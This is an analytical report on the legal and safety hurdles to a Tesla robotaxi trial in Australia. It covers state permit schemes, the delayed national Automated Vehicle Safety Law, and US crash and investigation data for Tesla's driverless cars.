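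The Victorian scheme allows testing "with or without a human 'driver'", according to *Victoria’s automated driving system (ADS) permit scheme* (2019). A permit can last up to three years, according to *Automated Driving Systems Permit* on ABLIS, a government listing of business licences. That would cover the wait for the national law if it arrives in 2029, as Tesla expects. When Victoria introduced the scheme, a corporation that broke a permit condition faced a fine of A$79,285, according to *Steering the future Victoria to welcome driverless cars* by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth. Tesla could easily afford that, so losing the permit is probably the stronger deterrent.

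Queensland has no special law for automated vehicle trials, so its transport department uses existing powers to exempt a vehicle from road rules, vehicle standards and registration requirements. A complete application takes up to four weeks to process, according to Business Queensland's *Apply for an automated vehicle trial permit*. But the applicant must first get the support of every council involved, which would mean at least three for a robotaxi service running from Brisbane into Logan and Ipswich.

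South Australia passed its law in June 2016, before Victoria and New South Wales, carsales reported. The state's Department of Infrastructure and Transport's *Automated Vehicle Trials Safety Assurance Framework* provides for a departmental advisory committee on trials.

In all four states, a trial that carries passengers may also have to comply with passenger transport law and the national disability standards. Business Queensland's *Automated vehicle trial application checklist* requires applicants to show how they will comply. To trial the Cybercab, which has two seats and room for a folded wheelchair, Tesla would have to explain how the car would serve passengers who can't get out of their wheelchairs. Tesla might be able to offer them a different vehicle, but neither of its current robotaxis is an obvious choice.

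### Trials so far

Australia's past trials show that states are willing to grant permits, but they were tiny compared with a robotaxi service.

The test car most similar to a Tesla with a safety driver was probably ZOE2, an electric Renault hatchback that a French research institute had converted into a level 4 prototype. The car cost A$1.5 million, and engineers supervised it on a set of approved roads in Shailer Park, south of Brisbane, according to iTnews' *Queensland debuts "most advanced" driverless car in Oz*. It later drove in Bundamba, in Ipswich. The Queensland Government's *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Pilot* adds that the car could drive itself at up to 50 km/h and that it warned the driver to take over before it reached the end of its route. It complied with the Australian Design Rules. Overtaking was a feature the institute might add later, as was pulling over, which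 a robotaxi has to do for every passenger.

ZOE2 completed its public-road trip at level 4, and the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads regarded the project as one of the most sophisticated in the country. The project's main purpose was to teach officials about roads and regulation, and it was not meant to show that a company could run a transport service.

The EasyMile EZ10, a slow shuttle bus with no steering wheel, is a better precedent for the Cybercab. Redland City Council and a motoring club ran one for six months from late 2019 on public roads on Karragarra, a small island in Moreton Bay with very little traffic. The trial shows that Queensland can approve a vehicle without normal controls, but given the department's concerns about crash protection, the state might not let one drive through central Brisbane at 60 km/h.

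Trials have also taken place at higher speeds. In 2019 Victoria gave the German engineering company Bosch the state's first permit for an automated driving system, along with a A$2.3 million grant, for tests on high-speed rural roads, according to MHD Supply Chain (2019). The toll-road company Transurban later tested a self-driving truck on Melbourne motorways. Transurban's *Automated Truck Trial* (2023) reports that the truck spent four weeks on a proving ground and then made seven trips on the road, with three trained safety drivers and an operator in the traffic control room. The truck drove itself for more than 370 kilometres, mostly at 80 km/h. A busy taxi might cover that distance in a day or two.

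Robotaxis have to deal with cyclists, roadworks, double-parked vans and passengers who want to stop somewhere awkward, all day and across a large area. A state can't learn much about how well they do this from a trial with one vehicle on a chosen route. It could learn more from Tesla's American service, but American roads and traffic rules are different.

### Two applications compared

Suppose Tesla applies for two small trials in the same city. In one, a Model Y drives itself with a safety driver at the wheel. In the other, a Cybercab has no controls and no one able to drive it. The steps below follow the National Transport Commission's *How to set up trials for automated vehicles in Australia* (2021).

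| Step | Model Y with a safety driver | Cybercab without controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the trial | Choose the roads and train the drivers | Also plan how to move a stranded car |
| 2. Ask the state for support in principle | Useful | Practically essential |
| 3. Apply to Canberra for import approval | Probably unnecessary for a car built for Australia | Necessary, with allowances for the missing controls |
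| 4. Import the car | Already in the country | Display cars are here, but can't use the roads |
| 5. Apply to the state for a trial permit | Needed, with a driver as the fallback | Needed, with an exemption from having a driver |
| 6. Register the car | Ordinary registration should do | Special permission likely |

Tesla already sells the Model Y in Australia, so the car has been through the national approval process. Tesla might need a test approval to import a modified Model Y from its American fleet, but it probably wouldn't need one for a local car with different software.

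A Tesla robotaxi would need a trial permit even with someone at the wheel, because its software would be an automated driving system. Tesla could avoid the permit by having an employee use FSD (Supervised), as any customer can. That would produce more data from Australian streets but would not test whether the car can drive without human supervision.

The Model Y trial is most likely to fail at step 5, where the state might find the safety plan inadequate or a Queensland council might object. Insurance could also cause delay. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads reported in 2020 that some applicants had struggled to find a suitable policy because insurers didn't know how risky the trials were. The applicants whose trials went ahead there all found cover eventually, and insurers can now draw on years of American robotaxi experience.

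The Cybercab could fail earlier in the process. If no state offered support at step 2, the federal government would have little reason to approve road use at step 3. The department could also refuse approval because of the car's crash protection, or limit it to a few cars or to private land. To use the Cybercabs now touring showrooms in a road trial, Tesla would need a new approval or a change to the one it has.

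At step 5, the state would have to accept that nobody aboard could drive. Laws in New South Wales and Victoria clearly allow this, and Queensland could grant an exemption. Registration at step 6 could be another obstacle, though less so in New South Wales, where the minister can order the registration authority to register a trial vehicle or can let it run unregistered.

Tesla could also start with the Cybercab prototypes that have steering wheels, so that a person could take over if needed while the state watched how the car performed. But switching to the production version, which has no steering wheel, would be a large enough change to need a fresh assessment, so Tesla would eventually have to make the harder case that the car is safe when nobody can take over.

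### What Canberra can grant alone

The federal government can't issue the road permits that Tesla wants for a 2027 trial. It can approve the import of test cars even if they don't meet all the Australian Design Rules. It can also encourage a state to take part, or help pay for a trial, as Victoria did for Bosch.

The same limit applies to the interim approvals that Tesla wants until the national law is ready. The federal government could make its own part more predictable, for instance by publishing the conditions under which it would let in a car without driver controls. It could also ask the states to recognise each other's permits, but each would have to agree. The only part of the national law it can speed up is its own bill.

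This makes it a little odd that Tesla made its request at the federal level. To test a Model Y with a safety driver, the company could probably apply to a state now, without federal help. It needs that help only if it wants to bring in vehicles that don't meet the national standards, such as the Cybercab.

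## What would the national law require, and when?

Australia's planned Automated Vehicle Safety Law (AVSL) would make a corporation responsible for a car that drives itself. The corporation, called an Automated Driving System Entity (ADSE), would need a certificate before putting an automated driving system (ADS) on the road and would have to keep the system safe throughout its working life. Ministers wanted the law in force by the end of 2026. Tesla now expects it in 2029, and governments are not known to have set a new date.

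### When nobody is driving

Australian traffic law depends heavily on the word "driver". The National Transport Commission says the states and territories have mostly copied their traffic rules from the Australian Road Rules, a model code it maintains for vehicles at SAE level 2 or below. A 2016 review found more than 700 barriers to automated vehicles in federal, state and territory laws, according to the commission's *The regulatory framework for automated vehicles in Australia* (2022).

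Mark Brady, a law lecturer at Charles Darwin University, led a study of one such barrier, which the researchers called the "driver dilemma". They found that most powers to stop a vehicle apply to its driver. South Australian law lets an officer direct a driver to stop, but defines a driver as a person. Queensland uses a similar definition, and its red-light rule also applies to drivers, according to Charles Darwin University's *But officer, I wasn’t driving!*. The researchers concluded that software is not a person, so a car driving itself legally has no driver.

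It is therefore unclear who would be responsible for an offence or a crash. In *Aussie road rules are not ready for self-driving cars*, Dudley-Nicholson quotes Brady's warning of "protracted litigation" and a "legal limbo" after a collision. The uncertainty seems greater for offences than for injuries. An injured person could at least try to sue the company behind the car, though proving that the software was at fault might be slow and expensive. But under the current rules, there might be nobody to fine for a traffic offence.

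Passenger transport laws have less of this problem. In New South Wales, officials can stop a taxi or hire car whoever is driving it, and Brady wants other traffic laws to follow that model. A robotaxi might therefore be easier to stop legally than a private car with the same software, but someone would still have to be responsible for its driving. In New South Wales and Victoria, the minister or the permit scheme can make a company responsible during trials. The AVSL and matching state laws would do the same for ordinary use.

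### Certifying the company

Tesla would have to pass two checks before it could supply a robotaxi for ordinary use. A new federal regulator would first have to certify Tesla as an automated driving system entity (ADSE), the company responsible for the vehicle's automated driving system. The Department of Infrastructure would then decide whether to approve the vehicle, which it could do only if Tesla was certified. Under the 2022 plan, the department would have done both jobs. The National Transport Commission split them in its 2024 version and said it would streamline the applications as far as possible.

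To be certified, a company would have to show that it had the skills and resources to keep the ADS safe over its whole life. The 2022 plan also required:

- a corporate presence in Australia
- evidence of sound finances, now and in future
- enough insurance to cover deaths, injuries and property damage that the system caused
- the ability to record data from the system and share it

Tesla already has a business in Australia and could probably meet the financial test. It seemed more concerned about the data rules. In its response to the government's 2024 consultation, Tesla called the certification requirements "sensible" but asked which data it would have to collect, how long it would have to keep them and how quickly it would have to hand them over.

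The company would also need a safety management system, which sets out how it finds and controls risks, and a protocol for dealing with police and emergency services. Brady and Kieran Tranter, a law professor at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out in *Submission Automated Vehicle Safety Reforms* (2024) that if each company wrote its own protocol, a police officer might have to recognise a car from a distance and remember which procedure applied to it. They wanted the regulator to encourage a small number of standard protocols. Tesla also wanted common standards, and noted that American states require such protocols but manufacturers there had not developed a shared one.

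### Approving the car

The government's first plan for approving vehicles had 11 safety criteria. A company would have had to show, for example, that its ADS obeyed traffic laws, could bring the car to a safe stop, resisted hacking and worked in Australian conditions. The department put the criteria into a draft Australian Design Rule in 2021. It later decided that a company's continuing duties belonged in the AVSL instead, and that the technical standard should follow one being developed at the United Nations.

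The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations agreed on that standard in June 2026. The forum writes common rules so that carmakers do not have to meet a different standard in every country. Its work on automated driving drew on two groups, one considering what an ADS should be able to do and the other how to verify that it could.

The Department of Infrastructure is writing a new Australian Design Rule to adopt the UN regulation, which will not take effect in Australia automatically. The rule will govern how companies design an ADS. The department does not appear to have said when the rule will be ready. The UN forum has also been removing obstacles to automated vehicles from its older regulations and developing new categories for vehicles with an ADS.

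Australia helped draft the regulation, and at the end of 2024 the working group was aiming for adoption by the end of 2026, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *2024 Annual Progress Report*. The forum finished about six months ahead of that target. This helps Tesla's argument for speeding up the AVSL, because the remaining work is now mostly up to Australian governments.

The regulation's effect on the Cybercab is harder to predict. Tesla itself certified that the car met American standards, but in Australia it would have to satisfy a regulator before supplying the car. The missing steering wheel might not prevent approval. In 2022 the National Transport Commission expected that vehicles without an operator would fail some design rules. It also expected that the department could still approve one if the applicant showed that it suited Australian roads and posed no unacceptable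 risk to public safety.

### Keeping the car safe on the road

Once its cars were in use, Tesla would have a general safety duty to ensure that the ADS operated safely "so far as is reasonably practicable". Australian law already uses this kind of duty for railways, heavy vehicles and commercial boats. A regulator or court would judge Tesla by what it could reasonably have done about a risk, rather than by a maximum number of crashes, and what was reasonable would change as technology improved.

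If Tesla learned that its cameras sometimes missed roadwork barriers when the sun was low, it might have to fix the software or keep its cars off certain roads at those times. The regulator could ask why Tesla hadn't added another sensor if other companies had solved the problem cheaply that way. Tesla's senior executives would also have a duty to take proper care that the company met its obligations.

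The ADSE would be responsible for the driving while the ADS was switched on. If a camera caught a robotaxi running a red light, the owner might receive the notice and nominate the ADSE as responsible, according to Stacks Law Firm's *Are driverless cars safe?*. If Tesla owned and ran the fleet, it might be both the owner and the ADSE. The nomination would matter more if Tesla sold Cybercabs to private buyers, as it has begun to do in the United States.

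More specific duties would cover reporting, recalls and information management, according to the National Transport Commission's *Keeping the Automated Driving System safe when it is on-road*. Under the 2022 plan, the department would handle recalls of vehicles it had approved, while the new regulator would oversee automated driving systems in use.

In 2024, the government asked how long companies should keep their data. Brady and Tranter suggested seven years for most of it, long enough to cover the usual time limits for injury and contract claims. The exception was position data that cars might constantly exchange with each other, which a company could delete after about 30 seconds unless there was a crash. Tesla preferred to agree on retention periods with the regulator. It also wanted a chance to remove confidential information before the regulator passed any data to a third party.

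#### Software updates

Tesla's most practical objection concerned software updates. A company would need authorisation for a significant modification to an ADS, and Tesla said it updated the driver-assistance software in its cars every two to three weeks. Tesla accepted that it should seek new certification if an update changed the SAE level or substantially changed where and when the system could drive. But it wanted to be free to make minor improvements, and asked whether raising the maximum speed in rain from 60 to 80 km/h would require full recertification.

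Tesla has a point, because a regulator could not repeat the whole process every fortnight, and delaying a safety fix could be dangerous. But an update can be important without changing where the car may drive. Tesla uses a single neural network for the whole driving task, so retraining it to handle one junction better might make it worse at another. A rule based only on operating conditions would not cover such a change. The regulator could instead let Tesla release routine updates as long as the company tested each one in an agreed way and reported any new problems.

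#### Remote operation

The AVSL may also regulate people who assist cars remotely. Tesla agreed in principle that an ADSE should be responsible for remote operation, but said a contract should set out how the ADSE shares this responsibility with any outside company it hires. Tesla also wanted the law to distinguish between advising a car and controlling it directly.

Tesla suggested that remote operators should hold a driver's licence from an Australian state, have no recent criminal record and receive suitable training. Its current operators hold American licences, which would not meet that standard. Brady and Tranter went further and recommended that operators work in Australia, where the connection would be shorter and courts could more easily hold them liable. They compared the job to flying a remotely piloted aircraft and wanted similar training.

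### Suspending a company, and what happens when one leaves

The new regulator would be able to investigate companies, enforce their duties and suspend or cancel their certificates. It would also publish a register identifying the company responsible for each ADS. In 2022 the commission expected the regulator to start small and grow with the market.

Tesla wanted limits on the power to suspend. It argued that an executive's departure, a change in corporate structure or a judgement about the company's financing should not be enough to justify a suspension. It also proposed partial suspensions, such as stopping a service at night if the safety problem occurred only in the dark. Partial suspension seems sensible for a well-understood fault. Tesla's argument about financing is weaker, because a company running out of money may cut back on monitoring and maintenance long before anyone is hurt.

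Tesla also asked the government to leave robotaxis off the register if their operator did not sell them. Tesla saw the register as a guide for people buying a car that either a human or its ADS could drive. The Cybercab no longer fits clearly into either group, because Americans can buy one but cannot drive it. The register could also help people who never buy an automated vehicle, such as a cyclist who has been hit by one and wants to know which company is responsible.

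If a company lost or gave up its certificate, its ADS could be switched off. The 2022 plan included a process for transferring a system to another ADSE, but a new company might be unwilling to take on Tesla's software or unable to maintain it. Brady and Tranter supported the framework as a whole but questioned its assumption that an ADSE would last as long as its cars. They noted that General Motors had recently left Australia after many decades, and that 43% of the country's registered vehicles in January 2023 were more than 10 years old.

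To protect owners, Brady and Tranter suggested requiring a company to keep its certificate for at least 20 years, or having an "ADSE of last resort", perhaps funded by licence fees, look after abandoned systems. They also suggested that every automated vehicle should be able to work as an ordinary car with its ADS removed. This would protect people in remote areas who rely on old cars, but it would rule out the production Cybercab. The requirement seems unnecessary for a robotaxi fleet, since the operator would bear the loss if its cars became useless. The case for it would be stronger if Tesla sold Cybercabs to Australian households.

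### What the states would have to do

The AVSL cannot do all this alone, because the federal Parliament has limited constitutional power over the people who use automated vehicles. In February 2022 ministers decided that the AVSL would be a Commonwealth law governing mainly the companies, and that the states and territories would pass matching laws. They rejected the model used for heavy vehicles, in which one state passes a law and the others apply it.

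The states would keep their existing powers over vehicles, roads and drivers. They would also set the rules for people in automated vehicles, such as whether someone can sleep in the driver's seat, and prepare their compulsory injury insurance schemes for crashes in which software was driving.

Tesla argued that robotaxi passengers should not need a licence or have to meet the alcohol limits for drivers. These exemptions are essential to its robotaxi business, as many people take a taxi because they can't drive or have been drinking. The exemptions make sense for a Cybercab, where passengers have no controls. In a Model Y, which has a steering wheel, the rule might have to depend on whether the passenger could take over.

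A robotaxi company would also still have to follow workplace safety laws and state passenger transport laws. In 2024, Tesla asked for a federal licence for commercial automated services, which would make it easier to operate across state borders. Such a licence would be a much bigger change than the faster coordination Tesla requested in October 2026, because states are responsible for regulating taxis.

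### How 2026 became 2029

Transport ministers agreed in 2016 to develop a national framework for automated vehicles. They approved the safety approach for new vehicles in 2018 and the main features of the AVSL in 2020. In May 2021 they set 2026 as the framework's start year. The February 2022 decision settled more details and confirmed a plan to pass the legislation and set up the regulator by the end of 2026.

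The department and the commission held another public consultation from April to June 2024 and received 63 submissions. Tesla told them it was unclear when the AVSL would be fully in force, and urged them to set clear timelines. According to a progress report that the Department of Infrastructure published on 17 November 2025, governments were still considering the responses at the end of 2024, and the states had not started to implement their own changes. The department's October 2025 action plan scheduled the AVSL and the new regulator for 2024–2027, subject to whatever timetable the ministers agreed.

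On 21 November 2025, the Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting announced the plan for conditional deployment in selected locations from 2027, but gave no new date for the Automated Vehicle Safety Law (AVSL). The law is still in development with less than a month of 2026 left, so the original 2026 target can't be met.

The 2029 date comes from Tesla's submission to the Senate, which, as quoted by Information Age, refers to the AVSL's "current expected implementation of 2029". In the quoted passage, Tesla does not say who expects this. No official source for the date has come to light, so it should not be treated as a government commitment. Tesla may have heard it from officials, or it may be the company's or the industry's own estimate. The date is plausible, given that governments still have to finish and pass the law, set up a regulator and change eight sets of state and territory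 laws.

### What could happen in 2027

A trial, conditional deployment and the start of the national law are separate events, and any of them could happen without the others.

| | Trial | Conditional deployment | AVSL in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Testing under a permit | Ordinary use in selected locations | Ordinary use under a national safety scheme |
| Who has to act | One willing state, and Canberra if the car needs a special import approval | A state that has updated its laws, probably with federal approval of the vehicles | The federal Parliament, the new regulator, and the states and territories |
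| Prospects for 2027 | Possible under current law | Planned, but no state is known to be ready | Unlikely |

Ministers have not publicly named the locations for conditional deployment, explained what the conditions would be, or said whether it could begin before the AVSL. If Tesla is right about 2029, deployment in 2027 would need some other legal basis, such as state legislation combined with conditional federal approvals. The National Transport Commission has suggested using existing federal approvals for trials, but not for ordinary commercial use.

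The commission's account of the 2027 plan does not name any state or territory that has made the necessary changes. New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia have laws for trials, but that does not mean they are ready for deployment. Besides amending its traffic laws, a state might need to train its police, adapt its registration system and settle its insurance rules. The commission had scheduled an assessment of the country's readiness for 2025–26, but no result is known.

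Ministers are not known to have made any further decision on automated vehicles in 2026. The communique from their 29 May meeting contains nothing about them (Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting, 2026). They planned to meet again in the second half of the year, which would be an obvious time to name the first locations, but the outcome of that meeting is not known.

Tesla has long wanted the option to go beyond trials. In the 2024 consultation, it opposed the idea of restricting automated driving to approved trials until the new framework was ready. It argued that existing laws might already allow "limited deployments" within a state, and that such a restriction would encourage developers to put other countries first. It also complained that different state requirements discouraged large trials, and proposed a federal code of practice like Britain's.

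### The case for speed and the case for waiting

Tesla argues that an earlier law would save lives and benefit the economy. Those claims depend on how safe the cars are and how quickly people adopt them. But someone worried about robotaxis could also have good reason to want the law sooner. If trials grow while the AVSL is delayed, more Australians will share the road with automated vehicles before there is a national regulator to oversee them. Trial permits have conditions and penalties, but these vary between states, and officials designed them for testing.

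There are also reasons to wait. Australia tried to move ahead of the UN with its 2021 draft design rule, then had to change course. A hurried AVSL could leave questions unresolved, such as which software updates need approval and who would support the cars of a company that left. The law would also be of limited use if police still lacked the power to stop the vehicles, or if the regulator had too few engineers to check companies' claims. The Transport Workers' Union also wants governments to decide, before automated vehicles arrive, how they will protect jobs.

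The 2021 mistake is a weaker reason for delay now that the UN regulation exists. The department could publish its draft design rule and the AVSL bill for comment while the states prepare their own laws. But Tesla's suggestion of bringing the AVSL forward to 2027 looks unrealistic, because governments would have less than 13 months to pass the law, hire and train a regulator, and certify the first company. They could more realistically aim for 2028, and use conditional deployment in one or two well-prepared states to find problems before the national scheme begins.

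## Is Tesla's driverless technology safe enough to test?

Tesla's software is probably safe enough for a small Australian trial with a safety driver, who can correct its mistakes. The case for a trial with nobody at the wheel is much weaker. Tesla's driverless cars had covered only about 3 million kilometres in the United States by the end of September 2026, and Tesla hasn't published enough about that driving for outsiders to compare it with human driving.

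### The 160 million kilometres

Tesla's main local evidence is the 160 million kilometres its customers have driven with FSD (Supervised) in Australia and New Zealand since September 2025. Information Age reported that Tesla argued in its Senate submission that the software had made accidents caused by tired, speeding or distracted drivers much less likely.

That may be true, but the distance doesn't measure how safe a driverless car would be, because a person was supervising the whole time. If the software started to pull out in front of a truck and the driver braked to prevent a crash, the trip still added to Tesla's total. Drivers also choose when to use the software. Many may turn it on for an easy motorway trip and off in heavy rain or a crowded car park, whereas a robotaxi has to handle whatever it meets within its service area.

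Distance driven also can't be used to judge safety without a crash count. The quoted parts of the submission don't give one, and outsiders can't easily produce one. *‘Supervised’ self-driving cars are here* points out that Australia doesn't require the makers of these systems to share data on crashes, near misses or the moments when the driver takes over.

### How far a car must drive to prove itself

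Even zero deaths in those 160 million kilometres would prove little. *Road Deaths Australia* (2026), from the federal transport research bureau BITRE, reports 1,325 road deaths in the year to June 2026, or 4.8 per 100,000 people. A fair test of a car needs a rate per kilometre. For illustration, if Australians drove about 265 billion kilometres a year, that toll would equal five deaths per billion kilometres. At that rate, 160 million kilometres would bring 0.8 deaths on average.

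If deaths occur independently, a system as dangerous as the average driver, with an average of 0.8 deaths over this distance, would have about a 45% chance (e^−0.8) of no deaths. A system twice as dangerous would still have a 20% chance.

To show with 95% confidence that a system's rate is below five deaths per billion kilometres, Tesla would need it to travel about 600 million kilometres without a death. A system with a rate of exactly five per billion would average about three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of having none. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 950 million kilometres. At the average pace since the launch, Tesla's customers would need roughly three more years to reach 600 million, and they would still be supervising the system.

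Twenty cars driving 200 kilometres a day each would cover about 1.5 million kilometres a year. At that rate, a trial would need more than 400 years to measure the risk of death reliably, so it has to measure events that happen much more often.

### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla's American robotaxis provide more relevant evidence, since some of them drive without a supervisor in the car. American companies must report their automated vehicles' crashes to the regulator, NHTSA. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026. A safety monitor was in the car in 19 of them, and the car was driverless in the other 24.

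The driverless fleet covered nearly 2 million miles (3.2 million kilometres) in that time, so it crashed about once every 80,000 miles. The crash rate was higher when monitors were aboard. Fortune (2026) put it at one crash every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes up to mid-January.

Tesla's driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but its fleet was also growing quickly, and crashes per mile appear to have fallen. Tesla had reported 380,000 driverless miles by late July, or about one crash every 42,000 miles. From then until the end of September, the figure was closer to one every 107,000. The dates don't match exactly and the numbers are small, so this is only weak evidence that the cars became safer. But it is hard to read it as evidence that they became less safe, as Motorhead argues from the monthly crash counts.

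Most of the crashes were minor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) mentions robotaxis hitting poles and dumpsters, and one collision with an SUV at 0.4 mph. Of the eight Cybercab crashes that NHTSA had recorded by mid-November, four involved driverless cars in Austin and four involved test cars with steering wheels and human supervisors. In one, another driver hit the Cybercab from behind. In another, the Cybercab crossed a footpath and drove off the kerb at 3 mph. The most worrying was a crash with a passenger car at 53 mph (85 km/h), for which Tesla listed the injuries as "unknown". Some of the eight are probably among Motorhead's 43, so the two counts shouldn't be added.

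Motorhead's count includes two injury crashes with monitors aboard, one of which put someone in hospital, and a driverless crash in the same "hospitalization" category. That category can include minor injuries. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September case in Dallas in which a Model Y drove over a pothole at 29 mph and one of its two riders later reported seeking medical care. The federal data lists it as a minor injury with hospitalisation.

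#### Crashes with a remote driver

In five of the crashes, a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. Four of those cars had stopped or couldn't continue on their own before the employee took over. In one crash in July 2025, the operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, stresses that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but the data consist of crash reports, so they wouldn't include a takeover that went well. The useful figure would be crashes per takeover, which Tesla hasn't disclosed. Still, Tesla has accepted a risk that its rivals avoid. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Two of Tesla's five reports also failed to list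 the remote operator as the driver, which was clear only from the written descriptions.

### Can anyone compare Tesla with human drivers?

Outsiders couldn't read those descriptions at first because Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold them as confidential business information. NHTSA later released some. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla was still the only company that regularly redacted details of crashes involving FSD (Senator Markey's office, 2026). NHTSA also doesn't require companies to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to take the distance from Tesla's announcements or estimate it.

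The human crash rate is just as uncertain. TechSpot gives two American benchmarks: one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, or one crash about every 200,000 miles after allowing for unreported crashes. Tesla's driverless cars crash about six times as often as human drivers by the first benchmark and about two and a half times as often by the second. Neither comparison is fair, because Tesla has to report bumps that a human driver would never mention.

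Comparing injuries would be fairer, but there have been too few. A single hospital-category crash in 2 million miles is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 360,000 miles to one per 80 million. A fair comparison won't be possible until Tesla publishes its distances by city and type of road, and its cars have driven much further.

Tesla does publish a comparison for the supervised software. It advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have, according to Motorhead. The two senators listed several problems with Tesla's method:

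- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag went off, but compared them with a federal count of crashes after which a vehicle was towed, which includes milder ones.
- It compared its own cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if FSD was on within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, which captures more cases where the software caused a problem and the driver switched it off too late.
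- A bad enough crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla.

All four make the software look safer than it is, though nobody outside Tesla can say by how much.

Some of the critics' figures have problems too. In July 2026, companies reported a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, four of them fatal (Lambert, *Tesla's record month*, 2026). That total combines FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, and more driving produces more crashes even if the software is improving. A crash with the software on may also be the driver's fault. After a Tesla ran into a Texas house and killed a woman, federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

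### The federal investigations

NHTSA also investigates possible defects, and several of its inquiries are relevant to a robotaxi trial. Most concern FSD (Supervised), but Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of the same software. The audit of how Tesla certified the Cybercab is separate from these inquiries.

| Subject | Vehicles | Incidents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility | 3.2 million | Nine crashes, one of them fatal | Open; NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026 |
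| FSD breaking traffic laws | 2.9 million | 58, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people | Opened October 2025; no outcome has emerged |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | About 1,000 | Four, none of them a crash | A petition, which NHTSA may grant or deny |
| Unexpected braking | 695,000 | Complaints dating from 2022 or earlier | Closed July 2026 |

NHTSA closed its inquiry into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles because it had seen little sign of danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The inquiry was four years old by then and has little bearing on the current software.

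The visibility inquiry is the most serious for Tesla. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), glare or airborne matter such as dust had impaired the cameras in the crashes the agency reviewed. The software either didn't detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the software, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that Tesla under-reported such crashes, because of gaps in how the company labelled its data.

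NHTSA's inquiry into FSD has reached the engineering analysis stage, which usually comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, though the agency has not concluded that FSD is defective. In July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA demanded the distance Tesla's cars had covered each month in each driving mode. It also demanded all the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of a car that relies on cameras alone. If Tesla provides the monthly distances and NHTSA publishes them, outsiders could finally calculate a proper crash rate for FSD.

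This fault would be worse in a robotaxi, which has no driver to respond to even a late warning. Low sun, dust and bushfire smoke are common in Australia, so a state should ask Tesla how its unsupervised software handles them before allowing trials without a safety driver.

The traffic-law inquiry mainly concerns cars driving through red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists six crashes after a car ran a red light, four of which injured someone. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since fixed the problem. Unlike one driver's misreading of an odd junction, a software mistake may occur in every car running that software, though Tesla can correct them all with one update. The inquiry has moved slowly, and in January 2026 Tesla still had 8,313 records to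 check by hand, according to NHTSA (2026).

The school-zone petition is the only one of the four directly about robotaxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes three videos the petitioner submitted. That's thin evidence, but a state could easily test for the problem on a closed track.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has the best published evidence that driverless cars can be safer than people. According to Waymo figures reported by Information Age (2026), its robotaxis had travelled 204 million kilometres by September 2025, with 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That distance is more than 60 times what Tesla's driverless cars had covered a year later.

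Waymo's method also avoids some of the problems with the Tesla comparisons. Waymo counts crashes above a set severity and compares its rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. That estimate comes mostly from police records and is adjusted for the areas where Waymo's cars drive. Bumps at walking pace don't distort the injury figures, and Waymo publishes its crash data so others can check it.

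There are still reasons for caution. Waymo does the calculation itself, and NHTSA doesn't require an independent check. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so Waymo could beat it without being safer than a sober taxi driver in a new car. The distance driven, 204 million kilometres, is also too short to establish whether Waymo's death rate is lower, since only about one death would be expected over that distance at the illustrative Australian rate. Transport writer David Zipper argued in Bloomberg in January 2026 that we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Markey and Blumenthal cited the article in their letter.

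Injury and crash counts also leave out other problems. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and people had to go out and retrieve them. The senators cite a news report that five Waymos blocked emergency crews at a shooting.

Waymo's safety record doesn't show that Tesla's cars are safe, because the two companies' cars have different sensors and software, and the companies operate in different areas and use remote staff differently. Waymo has shown that a driverless taxi can have a low injury rate, but a regulator still has to find out whether Tesla's does. For the same reason, a serious Waymo crash wouldn't prove that Tesla's cars were dangerous.

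### What is different in Australia

Tesla's supervised driving is most useful as preparation for local roads. The software has driven on the left for more than a year, and Tesla can learn from the mistake each time a driver takes over. *‘Supervised’ self-driving cars are here* lists some of the many mistakes the software made when Australian reviewers tried it at its launch: misreading signs, choosing the wrong lane, misjudging right of way, and navigating poorly when satellite coverage was weak. Tesla has updated the software many times since, so some of these faults may be gone.

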